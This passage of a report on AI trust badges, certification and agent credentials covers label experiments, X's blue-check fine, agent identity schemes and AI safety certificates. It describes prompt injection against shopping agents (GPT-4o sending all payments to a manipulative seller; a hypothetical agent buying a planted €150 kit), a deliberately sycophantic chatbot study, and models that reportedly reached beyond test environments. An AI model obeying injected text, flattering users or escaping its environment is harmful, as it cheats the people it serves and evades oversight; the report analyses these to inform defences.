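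The interviewees also had trouble with some of the label's terms. Eleven of the 12 said the label's definition of security covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". A certifier can therefore apply a criterion as written and still leave most readers with the wrong idea of what it checked.

### What people make of a missing label

In the break-even model, a badge protects people mostly by making them wary of operators who lack one. Pfeuffer's participants were not especially wary, and rated products with no label about as highly as products with a yellow one. Pfeuffer (2025) found the same thing in an earlier experiment with 102 people and labels for data security and privacy, reported in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*.

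Pfeuffer considers this a bias, because the participants had no information to justify an intermediate rating. That seems a little harsh, since someone who knows nothing about a product has to guess. The middle of the scale is a reasonable guess, particularly in the 2026 experiment, where the three colours appeared equally often.

Buyers' guess that unlabelled products deserve a yellow label would still cause problems for a voluntary scheme. A company that expects a red label would do better without one, and a company that expects yellow would gain nothing by applying. Buyers would then see only green labels, so the traffic-light scheme would work like an ordinary certificate. Buyers might eventually learn to assume the worst about unlabelled products, but a law requiring every product to show its grade would be more reliable.

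De Almeida and colleagues found that a label on one AI system makes people more suspicious of another, unlabeled system. In their third experiment, all participants judged two systems. One group saw a label on the first system only, while the other group saw no labels.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Group that saw a label | Group that saw none |
|---|---|---|
| First system: competence | 5.06 | 4.27 |
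| First system: intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Second system, unlabelled: competence | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Second system, unlabelled: intention to use | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label raised the competence rating of the system that had it by 0.79 points and lowered the rating of the system that didn't by 0.29. If the share of people a deceiver fools changed in proportion to these ratings, badges would reduce deception as long as the false-pass rate stayed below about 27%. The ratings for intention to use give a threshold of about 31%. Both thresholds are only illustrations, because nobody has shown that the share of people fooled changes this way.

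They are probably optimistic as well. Every participant read that some AI systems have certification labels, and each unlabelled system came with a sentence saying that it had not received one. A vendor without a certificate is unlikely to say so on its website. If buyers have to notice the missing label themselves, many won't, as the browser experiments showed, and the tolerable rate falls towards zero. The suspicion also falls on honest companies that haven't applied yet. De Almeida and colleagues point out that this would be a particular problem if certification were slow or biased.

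### Experiments that also vary how good the AI is

To test whether a certificate improves people's decisions, researchers need to vary both the quality of the AI and whether it has a certificate. Wischnewski and colleagues did this in a 2026 experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The system was either reliable or unreliable, and came with or without a certificate. OwnYourAI, an AI consultancy, summarizes the main results in *Certified But Imperfect*.

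Before using the system, people trusted it more if it was certified (an average of 3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, the certificate no longer directly affected either rating, and the system's reliability mattered most. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a certificate, and this disappointment lowered their trust in it. Similarly, when Tausch and colleagues told participants how FinBot's investments had turned out, a gain or a loss changed their trust far more than the quality mark had.

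This is encouraging for products that people use repeatedly and whose mistakes they can see. A bad system will eventually lose the advantage its certificate gave it, and the certifier may lose some credibility too. Experience helps much less against a fraudster who needs to fool each victim only once. It also helps little when users can't see the failures, which may be the case when customers' emails leak.

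The most favourable result comes from OwnYourAI, which reports that users of an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if the system was certified. The summary presents this as evidence that certificates guide people towards appropriate use.

That conclusion also depends on how often people accept wrong advice, because a certificate could make them accept all advice more readily. Suppose a user and an AI system disagree on 100 cases with two possible answers, and a certificate raises the share of the AI's advice the user accepts from 50% to 70%, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the AI is right in 60 of these cases, the user gains 12 correct answers and loses 8. If the AI is right in only 40, the user gains 8 and loses 12. Acceptance of correct advice rises by the same amount in both scenarios, but the certificate helps the user in the first and harms the user in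 the second. OwnYourAI doesn't report how often people accepted wrong advice, so its finding is consistent with either result.

OwnYourAI summarises a 2026 study that interviewed 15 experts and 15 lay users. The lay users were more positive about certification. Both groups preferred independent certifiers and, for high-risk systems, wanted mandatory certification, tests under real conditions and frequent re-checks. The experts added that, in medicine, a certifier should assess how well doctors perform together with the AI. Testing the AI alone would not show whether doctors have stopped checking it, which can lead to bad decisions even when the system is accurate.

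### Bad grades may be more useful than good ones

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports an experiment that measured decisions directly. Participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell truth from lies with advice from an AI system. When they relied on a poor system without knowing its quality, they did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered once they learned how good the system was. A good system helped them whether or not they knew its quality.

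In this experiment, information about quality was useful because it exposed the bad adviser. An ordinary certificate signals a bad system only by its absence, which people may overlook or take to mean average quality. A public register of systems that failed a test, or a compulsory red label, would identify bad systems explicitly. Certifiers that depend on applicants' fees have little reason to provide either.

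But an explicit warning doesn't always work. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

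A banner stayed above the chat for three of the four groups. One banner said only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect. Another added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last one added that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The table gives the differences from the group without a banner, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning with harms |
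|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Belief that the chatbot was objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one had been in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot without reducing its influence on them, and that such labels may therefore give a false sense of protection. If they had measured only trust, the warnings would have appeared to work.

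The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The effect on people's belief that they were right is almost as large as the effect on perceived objectivity, although only the effect on objectivity is statistically significant. The researchers had decided beforehand that effects below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, and the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 in people's belief that they were right, so a modest benefit is still possible. But the longer warning almost certainly did not make people meaningfully more willing to repair the conflict.

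Even the clearest effects were small given how directly the banners described the problem. Browser warnings worked better when they covered the page and made people stop, whereas these banners stayed in the background while the chatbot kept agreeing. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a general warning may not feel personally relevant, because people tend to think flattery works on others. They recommend changing the chatbot's behaviour, for instance by having it ask questions before it takes the user's side.

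### AI agents read badges too

The reader of a badge may increasingly be an AI agent shopping for someone. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's price, rating, page position and tags. The agents were more likely to buy products the platform endorsed and less likely to buy those tagged "sponsored".

A platform's endorsement may indicate quality in a real shop, and a careful human shopper might respond to it in the same way, so this result doesn't show that the agents were gullible. As with the experiments on people, it shows that badges influence agents, but it can't show whether agents trust the right ones.

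Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft tested false badges in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents order from businesses' agents. Some businesses claimed invented credentials, such as a mention in the Michelin restaurant guide. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted this and every other manipulation in the test. Two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent more money to businesses that made up credentials or popularity. GPT-4o was mainly vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a seller hides instructions to the agent in its text. Under that attack, it sent all its payments to the manipulative seller.

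Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results are a poor guide to how today's leading agents would behave. These findings still suggest that the choice of model can matter a great deal, and a shopper may not know which model an agent uses.

People differ in what they fall for, but thousands of customers may use AI agents that run on the same model. A fraudster could privately try hundreds of versions of an invented credential on that model, then use the most effective one on all of those customers. The shared model also helps defenders, because a developer who fixes the weakness protects every customer in one update, which training could not do for human shoppers.

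The safest approach is to leave judging the badge entirely to ordinary software rather than a language model. When a model reads "certified" on a product page, it is reading the seller's own text. Software can request a digitally signed certificate, check the signature against the issuer's public key, and confirm that the certificate names this vendor and hasn't expired or been withdrawn. More persuasive wording doesn't change the result of these checks. If any check fails, the program can remove the claim before the language model sees it, or refuse the purchase.

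Like the banks' systems that check website certificates, such a program would notice a missing badge every time. But a valid signature proves only that the issuer granted the certificate, so the program would just as consistently accept one granted to a dishonest vendor or for an unsafe system.

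## Does verifying who runs an account, a program or an AI agent show that it is honest?

A badge or signed certificate for an account, program or AI agent often confirms only who runs it. That can't show that the operator is honest, but it may make dishonesty riskier, because platforms know whom to ban and victims know whom to pursue.

### Twitter's blue check before and after it went on sale

Twitter introduced verified accounts in 2009, after the baseball manager Tony La Russa sued the company over an account that impersonated him, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe’s 120 Million X Decision*. A blue badge with a white tick meant Twitter had confirmed that the account belonged to the person or organisation it named. Staff could contact them before granting the badge, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025).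 Users also came to treat the badge as a sign of importance and credibility, though it never certified that the holder told the truth.

In November 2022, Twitter began selling its verification badge to anyone for $8 a month. Impostors bought it at once. One posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free, and the real company apologised for the confusion. Twitter paused sales and resumed them in December with more checks for impersonation.

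During the launch, Twitter gave a second, grey mark to accounts it had verified under the old rules. Kaspersky's *Scammers with blue checkmarks on Twitter X* says Twitter soon dropped the grey mark because it made the paid one meaningless. If so, much of the paid badge's appeal came from people confusing it with the old one.

X, called Twitter until 2023, now requires a subscriber to have a display name, a photo, recent activity and a confirmed phone number, and to show no signs of deception. Anonymous and fictitious accounts qualify, and the Commission gives a Donald Duck account as an example. Subscribers can also choose to show X a government identity document. X then labels their profiles "This account has been ID verified", while other subscribers' profiles are labelled "This account is verified".

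### The European Commission's case against X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026), €45 million of this was for the check mark. The rest concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The check mark broke the law because it suggested that X had verified people when it hadn't. The Act doesn't require platforms to verify their users, according to the Polish regulator's summary, UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025).

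The Commission argued that X had kept the badge's appearance while replacing the check behind it. The Commission calculated from X's own figures that staff spent at most 53 to 79 seconds on each application, assuming they worked 40 to 60 hours a week on nothing else. A user had to click three times and open a separate help page to find out what the badge meant. X conceded in its risk assessment that some users might mistakenly believe it had verified subscribers' identities, but told the Commission that it had never tested how users understood the badge.

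The decision cites a survey by Xiao and colleagues in which more than half of respondents thought the badge still required proof of identity. The researchers also tracked 2.85 million accounts and found that those promoting cryptocurrencies more commonly gained the badge after the change. This looks like the adverse selection that Edelman found among TRUSTe's clients. The finding doesn't give a false-pass rate, because some cryptocurrency promoters are honest and nobody knows how many dishonest applicants X turned away.

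The decision also describes individual frauds. In one, a customer who complained about a missing refund from a travel company ended up talking to an impostor with a badge. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wrote in July 2026 that nearly all the accounts pushing dubious investments on X had the badge, but it gave no count.

A former Twitter employee told the Commission that charging for accounts could deter some spammers but not governments that interfere in elections. For the same reason, a fee would not deter many frauds. A spammer who needs 10,000 accounts would pay $80,000 a month, but an impostor needs only one convincing account, which costs $8 a month, and a single $500 fraud would cover that fee for five years. X also shows subscribers' replies more prominently, so the badge increases a deceiver's reach as well as credibility.

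X replied that the law was unclear, that users generally knew the badge's new meaning, that the survey proved little, and that the old system also had flaws. Some of this is fair. Xiao and colleagues published the survey in 2023, when the change was recent, so more users may understand it now. The old system, which Musk called a "lords & peasants system", also refused a badge to most honest people because they weren't famous. X's argument that any verification system makes mistakes is weaker, because X's rules allow anonymous accounts to have the badge, so giving them one isn't a mistake.

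Fabbri (2026) argues in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that outsiders could in principle reproduce the Commission's conclusions without confidential data. That is true of the three clicks and the survey, but outsiders can't check the review times because the released text omits the figures behind them.

X and Musk appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial" in a statement that Bitdefender quotes. In March it paid the fine while continuing its appeal, according to TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026). AFP's *X offers changes to blue checkmarks to EU* (2026) reported that X had proposed changes to the check mark. In July the Commission accepted X's plans for its advertising archive and for researchers' access, but its announcement, *Commission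 accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), does not mention the check mark. BEUC wrote that month that the badge still looked the same and that subscriptions cost as little as $3.

In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's appeal, arguing that the Commission had exceeded its authority. The Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The court had not ruled by then.

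### Verified extensions and scanned models that caused harm

Software stores often check the program as well as its publisher, but the program can change after the check. Google gives some browser extensions (small programs that add functions to a browser) a "Featured" badge in the Chrome Web Store after its staff have reviewed them. In July 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that 18 extensions for Chrome and Microsoft's Edge, installed by about 2.3 million people, tracked the pages users visited and could redirect them to other sites. One, a tool for copying colours from web pages, had a verified mark, featured placement and more than 800 reviews. Several had been harmless, some for years, until an update added the tracking.

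Koi Security described a similar case that December. Urban VPN Proxy, a privacy extension with a Featured badge and about six million Chrome users, had been recording people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots since an update in July. The publisher's privacy policy mentioned the collection, but probably few users read it.

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, scans uploaded files and flags those that look unsafe. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models containing malicious code that the scan had not flagged. Hugging Face removed both within a day of learning about them. ReversingLabs thought someone was more likely testing an attack method than attacking anyone, so the models may not have harmed anybody.

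These cases show that false passes occur, but the two sites host so many extensions and models that a few cases can't show how often. They also suggest different remedies. Hugging Face needed a better scan, whereas Google could have withheld the Featured badge from each new version until someone reviewed it. Waiting for review would delay honest publishers' updates, including urgent security fixes.

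### How an AI agent proves whom it works for

An AI agent that places an order has no face or handwriting for a shop to recognise, and its operator may run thousands of copies. An agent credential is a digitally signed record that links the agent to its operator and to what it is authorised to do. The method relies on a pair of keys: the agent signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check those signatures with the matching public key. A typical scheme, close to the one that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, propose, works as follows:

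1. An issuer checks the operator, for example by finding the company in an official register and confirming that it controls its web address.
2. The operator creates a pair of keys for the agent. The issuer signs a record that contains the agent's public key, the operator's name, the actions the agent may take and an expiry date.
3. When the agent wants to place an order, the shop sends it a new random number. The agent signs its order together with that number and attaches the credential.
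4. The shop uses the issuer's public key to check the credential, then uses the agent's public key to check the order. It also confirms that the credential covers this kind of order, has not expired and is not on the issuer's list of revoked credentials.

If someone changes the delivery address after the agent signs the order, the signature no longer matches. The random number prevents a thief who has recorded a valid order from sending it again later.

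Verification gets harder when an agent passes part of its job to another agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that each step in such a chain should narrow the permissions. OAuth 2.0, the standard that many apps use to request access to an online account, handles one such step well but cannot follow a longer chain. A shop that deals with the third agent in a chain may therefore not be able to confirm that any customer authorised the purchase.

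Otsuka and colleagues also distinguish four things that a credential might identify:

| What the credential identifies | What a valid credential can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model | Which model the operator uses | How the operator has configured it |
| A configured agent | Its instructions and tools | What it reads while working |
| A running process | Which program on which machine sent a message | What that program will do next |
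| Delegated authority | Who permitted which actions | Whether a particular action serves that person |

A credential for a configured agent does not show what the agent is capable of. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave showing that a malicious agent could win most of the available tasks by exaggerating its abilities, without faking its identity. Their scheme therefore also requires the agent to give evidence of its current state, such as its workload. In tests on a blockchain, the checks took seconds and cost less than a dollar. But the scheme's security analysis assumes that issuers do their job correctly, so it doesn't cover a swindler who obtains a genuine credential.

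### A harmful order that passes every check

Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to buy a printer cartridge for about €40. The agent's credential names its operator, a reputable company, allows purchases of up to €200 and is valid for another month. While comparing cartridges, the agent opens a web page where a sentence written for AI agents says the printer now also needs a €150 maintenance kit. The agent acts on this claim and orders the kit from the online marketplace seller who planted the sentence.

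The marketplace confirms that the issuer's signature on the credential is genuine, that the agent's key signed the order, that the credential has not expired or been revoked, and that €150 is below the limit. It accepts the order, and the customer pays for a useless kit.

The signature proves that the agent sent this order and that nobody altered it afterwards, but the deception happened earlier, when the agent decided what to buy. The credential may even have made things worse, because a marketplace that would have questioned an anonymous €150 order could accept this one.

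If the customer had signed a narrower mandate, for one cartridge costing at most €50, the marketplace's software could have rejected the kit, and the largest possible loss would have fallen from €200 to €50. A fraudster could still have sold the agent a fake cartridge for €50. Narrow mandates are also impractical for open-ended jobs such as planning a holiday, where customers want the agent to make many of the choices.

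In the dispute that follows, the customer can use the signed order to prove which company's agent bought the kit, and the marketplace can use it to prove that the agent had permission to spend €150. Ordinary consumer law may settle some cases like this, but Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

### The case for identifying agents anyway

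Without a credential, the customer might never find out whose agent a marketplace had dealt with, especially if several agents had passed the task along. Alan Chan and colleagues make this argument in a 2024 paper, *IDs for AI Systems*. They write that it may be unclear whom to investigate after an incident, or whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They compare IDs for AI systems to aircraft identifiers, which pick out a particular plane and also lead to information about others of the same type. They think such IDs are most justified where AI systems can do a lot of damage, for instance by making payments or contacting people.

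Within a company, separate identities make it possible to trace an action to a particular AI agent. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If twenty agents share a key and one starts deleting customer records, the log shows only that the key was used, and the company has to block all twenty to stop the faulty one. With separate credentials, it could identify that agent and revoke only its access.

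Verifying identity also makes bans more effective. Suppose a platform bans a fraudulent operator after two days of activity. If the operator can return under a new name a day later, it is active for two days out of every three, or about 243 days a year. If it must first register a new company, which takes two weeks, it is active for two days out of every sixteen, or about 46 days a year. With these invented numbers, the identity check would prevent about four-fifths of the harm without detecting any dishonest applicant in advance. The check works even if customers never look at the badge, because the platform enforces the ban.

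An operator with a legal name and assets can be worth suing, which gives it a reason to test its agents before releasing them. An anonymous operator has much less to lose. A certificate about an agent's behaviour is also useful only if the agent's identity can be verified, because otherwise an untested agent could present another agent's certificate.

The cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has published a concept paper on agent identity with five areas of focus, and in February 2026 NIST's centre for AI standards started an initiative on AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues think the concept paper's direction is sound but note that it contains no guidance on how to build anything.

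### Stolen keys, shell companies and changed models

A ban or a lawsuit helps only if the named operator is in control. In July 2020 attackers used Twitter's internal tools to take over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Apple and others, and posted a bitcoin scam that collected more than $100,000. Twitter had correctly verified the prominent accounts, and their badges made the scam more believable.

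A thief who steals an agent's private key can sign orders that pass every check until the operator notices and the issuer revokes the credential. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage. If a key is stolen at a random moment and nobody notices, a one-year credential stays usable for another six months on average, and a one-day credential for twelve hours. Quick expiry doesn't help if the thief controls the operator's computer, which will keep renewing the credential.

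Fraudsters can pass an identity check by using shell companies. An issuer of agent credentials that relied on a company register could repeat the mistake of the issuer that gave a website certificate to a company called "Identity Verified". In the example of the banned operator, most of the benefit of verification came from the two weeks needed to set up each new company. A well-organised fraudster would register thirty companies in advance and lose almost no time between bans. Issuers could demand to know who really owns each company, but some people will pose as owners for a fee.

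An honest operator can also change its agent. If it replaces the agent's model but keeps the same key, the agent's signatures remain valid, although the agent may behave quite differently. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, argue that any assurance about an agent should apply to one particular deployment, which they define to include the model version, tools, access rights, operating environment and accountable person. A change to any of these could void the assurance or require new tests.

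A credential could follow the same principle by including a code computed from the agent's configuration, so that a new configuration would need a new credential. That might work for a refund agent that changes twice a year, but it would be much harder at BNY, a bank where 20,000 employees are building agents on one platform, according to Hsu and colleagues. They suggest that such platforms enforce common limits in software and generate the basic records for each agent largely automatically. Someone would still have to confirm that the running agent is the one in the record. Otsuka and colleagues note that operators can run many copies of a model at once, and that only a link to particular hardware could enforce uniqueness.

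Even an unchanged agent is not fully predictable, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential can't guarantee how an agent will behave, although it can verify what the agent is.

### Privacy, exclusion and the word "verified"

Identification also has drawbacks for honest people. Xu and colleagues' scheme gives each agent an identifier on a public blockchain, where anyone can look it up. If a person's agent used the same identifier to buy medicine, book a clinic and order groceries, the businesses could combine their records and perhaps work out who the person was. The agent could instead use a different identifier for each business, and only the issuer would know who was behind them, revealing it if a court ordered it to. But the issuer would then hold a sensitive list that thieves and governments would want to see.

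Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous. Under X's current rules, a dissident can have a badge without revealing a name to the public or showing X an identity document. A strict identity scheme would deny the dissident a badge or require a document that might later leak. The Commission objects to presenting anonymous accounts as verified, not to the accounts themselves.

A strict scheme for agents could shut out small developers in the same way. Otsuka and colleagues list the risk of a "two-tiered web" in their evaluation of a proposal by the OpenID Foundation, a standards group. Websites might admit agents from a few large, approved operators and block the rest, including a student's harmless price-comparison tool.

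People may still mistake a verified identity for approval. Nobody appears to have tested how customers interpret agent credentials, but the survey of Twitter users and the SEC's cases against fake advisers give reason to expect this mistake. More specific wording might help. From "Operated by Example Ltd", a customer can tell roughly what the issuer checked, but with "verified agent" they have to guess. The mistake matters less where software reads the credential and uses it only to decide whom to admit and whom to hold responsible.

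### Schemes in use in late 2026

Credentials for AI agents are most developed inside companies. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidance documents in April 2026 and rated only one approach, WIMSE/SPIFFE, as ready for production. It issues short-lived certificates to running programs so that a company's systems can recognise each other, but it does not cover what those programs are allowed to do. MCP, the most common way to connect agents to tools, does not cover identity, though it now supports a version of OAuth for granting access.

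Agent identity is more fragmented between companies. The start-up Vouched sells "Know Your Agent" checks modelled on banks' identity checks on customers, and HUMAN Security helps websites distinguish authorised agents from malicious bots. Visa and Mastercard both introduced schemes in 2025 that let merchants recognise approved shopping agents. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the products on the market use incompatible credentials and rely on different issuers, so a credential that works on one website may not work on another.

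For human accounts, Meta already sold a badge that requires a government photo ID, and in September 2026 it introduced a free one called "Facebook Verified". In *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, written for the British campaign group Clean Up the Internet, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) take the free badge as evidence that platforms can afford to verify users without charging them. But they think the scheme falls short of what users should get and want the regulator Ofcom to set a standard for how robust such checks must be.

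The absence of a free badge could also be more informative than the absence of a paid one. If most honest Facebook users had the free badge, a stranger without it would deserve more suspicion, particularly one asking for money. This would help only if people noticed the missing badge or Facebook acted on it, such as by limiting how many strangers an unverified account can message.

None of the companies running these schemes appears to have published a sound estimate of the schemes' effect on fraud. A lower fraud rate among orders with credentials would not show that credentials prevent fraud, because the operators who adopt them may already be more honest. Suppose a marketplace receives a million orders a month, of which 3,000 are fraudulent. It introduces credentials, and reputable operators adopt them first. A month later, half of the orders carry a credential, and 500 of those are fraudulent,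 compared with 2,500 of the others. The fraud rate is one-fifth as high among orders with credentials, but the total is still 3,000. To find out whether credentials prevent fraud, the marketplace would have to require them for a random selection of sellers and compare total losses with those at the remaining sellers. It would also have to check whether fraudsters had moved to the sellers that didn't require credentials.

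## What do current and proposed AI safety certificates check?

An agent credential can confirm who operates an AI agent, but buyers will also want to know whether the agent works safely. Four schemes partly address this. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and CE marking will show that a maker claims its AI system complies with EU law. AIUC-1 covers how a particular agent behaves under attack. The White House Accord, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, provides for outside checks on the safety controls of companies that build the most capable models.

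| | ISO/IEC 42001 | CE marking (EU AI Act) | AIUC-1 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How an organisation manages AI | Whether a high-risk system meets legal requirements | One agent's behaviour and the controls around it | Whether a developer's controls work as intended |
| Who checks | A certification firm | Usually the maker, sometimes an approved outside body | AIUC tests the agent and an auditor reviews the controls | An outside auditor or evaluator |
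| Who pays | The organisation | The maker | The vendor | The developer |
| What the public can read | The certificate and its scope | The maker's declaration, for many systems | The certificate and a registry entry | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it |
| How long it lasts | Three years, with yearly visits | Until the system changes substantially, or at most four or five years if an outside body certified it | One year, with quarterly retests | No fixed term |
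| Public mark | Yes, but not on products | Yes | Yes | No |

In all four schemes the company under examination pays for the check, as TRUSTe's clients did.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the organisation

To earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an organisation has to write an AI policy, put people in charge of carrying it out, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and act on what it finds. The organisation decides which of the 38 controls in the standard's annex apply and must justify leaving any out. An auditor then reads records and interviews staff to check whether the organisation does what its documents describe.

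The standard doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. Two vendors of refund agents could hold the same certificate even if one tolerates a leaked email once a year and the other once a week, as long as each has assessed the risk and followed its own plan.

A check on management can still reveal things that a product test would miss, such as whether anyone reads customers' reports of failures or retests the agent after an update. It may also stay useful longer, because a test result applies to one version of an agent, while a sound procedure for approving updates should help with every later version.

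Under the rules for firms that certify management systems, a client may not put the certification mark on a product or use it in any other way that suggests the product itself meets a standard. But a vendor can put the mark at the foot of a web page that sells an AI agent, and few visitors will know the rule.

Accounting firms have begun to compete for this work. By July 2026, the firm Aprio had been accredited to certify organisations against an international AI governance standard, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

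### CE marking is mostly the maker's own statement

A CE mark is a maker's statement that a product meets the EU laws that apply to it. The AI Act will require makers of "high-risk" AI systems to use the mark. These systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who can borrow money, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices.

For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, nobody outside the company has to check the system. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, checks it against the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, then writes technical documentation, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices. A CE mark on a hiring tool will not be a certification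 in the strict sense, because the maker is vouching for itself.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the meantime, a talking toy can carry a CE mark because it meets EU rules on toys and radio equipment. The mark looks the same whichever law it refers to, so it doesn't show a parent whether anyone has considered what the toy might tell a child.

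The threat of punishment makes the declaration somewhat more credible. A maker that breaks the rules for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and authorities can order the system off the market. This makes the mark more expensive for dishonest makers than for honest ones, as Spence's model requires, but only in proportion to the chance of discovery. A 1% chance of a €5 million fine has an expected cost of €50,000, which many dishonest makers would risk for access to the whole EU market.

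The retailer's refund agent probably won't need a CE mark under the AI Act, because handling refunds isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties that don't lead to a mark. A buyer shouldn't take a missing CE mark as a sign that a system is dangerous or is legally classed as high-risk.

### AIUC-1 tests the agent itself

AIUC-1 comes closest to checking what the retailer wants to know, because testers attack the agent to see what it does. Its requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

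Quarterly retests are better than annual ones for software that changes often. Suppose a vendor updates its agent every month and AIUC tests it right after every third update. Customers would use a tested version for about one month in three and rely on a test of an earlier version the rest of the time. With annual tests, they would use a tested version for only about one month in twelve.

In October 2026 the AICPA, a professional body for accountants, joined with AIUC to offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2 audits of companies' security controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this promising because it combines established audit practice with tests that keep up with new risks. Desai runs Schellman, which audits companies for AIUC-1, and so has a commercial interest in its success.

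Another good argument for the pairing is that software companies may be willing to add agent tests to an audit they have to buy anyway. But the tests can't make up for a careless SOC 2 auditor, and the allegations against Delve concern that kind of failure.

Vendors also have more auditors to choose from. In November Sensiba (2026), one of the hundred largest American accounting firms, announced its accreditation as an AIUC-1 assessor. More assessors should shorten queues like the one that held back BBBOnLine, but they also make it easier for a vendor to find a lenient one, unless AIUC is willing to revoke the accreditation of lenient assessors.

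### How a narrow finding becomes a claim of general safety

AIUC-1 also shows how a careful finding can lose its caveats before it reaches a customer. Suppose the vendor of the refund agent earns the certificate and its staff describe the result four times, each time more briefly.

| Where the statement appears | Statement | What it newly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | In March, version 4 of the refund agent passed AIUC's tests, and an auditor found the required controls in place | – |
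| Product page | Our refund agent is AIUC-1 certified | The version and the date |
| Company home page | We are AIUC-1 certified | Which of the company's agents AIUC tested |
| Advertisement | Independently verified safe AI | What the tests covered, and which controls the auditor checked only on paper |

Most people would accept the product page as a fair summary. The home page is less precise, and the advertisement is misleading, although nobody who reworded the claim along the way would see their own change as a lie. A retailer who sees only the advertisement might let the vendor's new bookkeeping agent pay invoices, even though nobody outside the vendor has tested that agent.

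Real announcements tend to use the broader wording. The AICPA and AIUC say their joint offering provides the first "comprehensive, independent review" of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). "Comprehensive" is a strong word for a scheme in which the vendor decides which agents to submit. In November, the software company BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). That statement may be accurate, but a platform can run many agents, and a customer would have to read the certificate to learn which ones it covers.

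AIUC could reduce the problem by printing the agent's name, its version and the date of the last test on the mark. In the break-even model, this would lower the share of people a badged deceiver fools. It would cost almost nothing, though vendors would probably like the mark less.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

AIUC-1 covers agents that companies sell to other companies, while the White House Accord on Super Intelligence concerns the developers of the underlying models. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that three of these companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments.

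The signatories agreed to four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they pursue the goals it intended, particularly where they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It also makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
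3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", in the words that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes from the document.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

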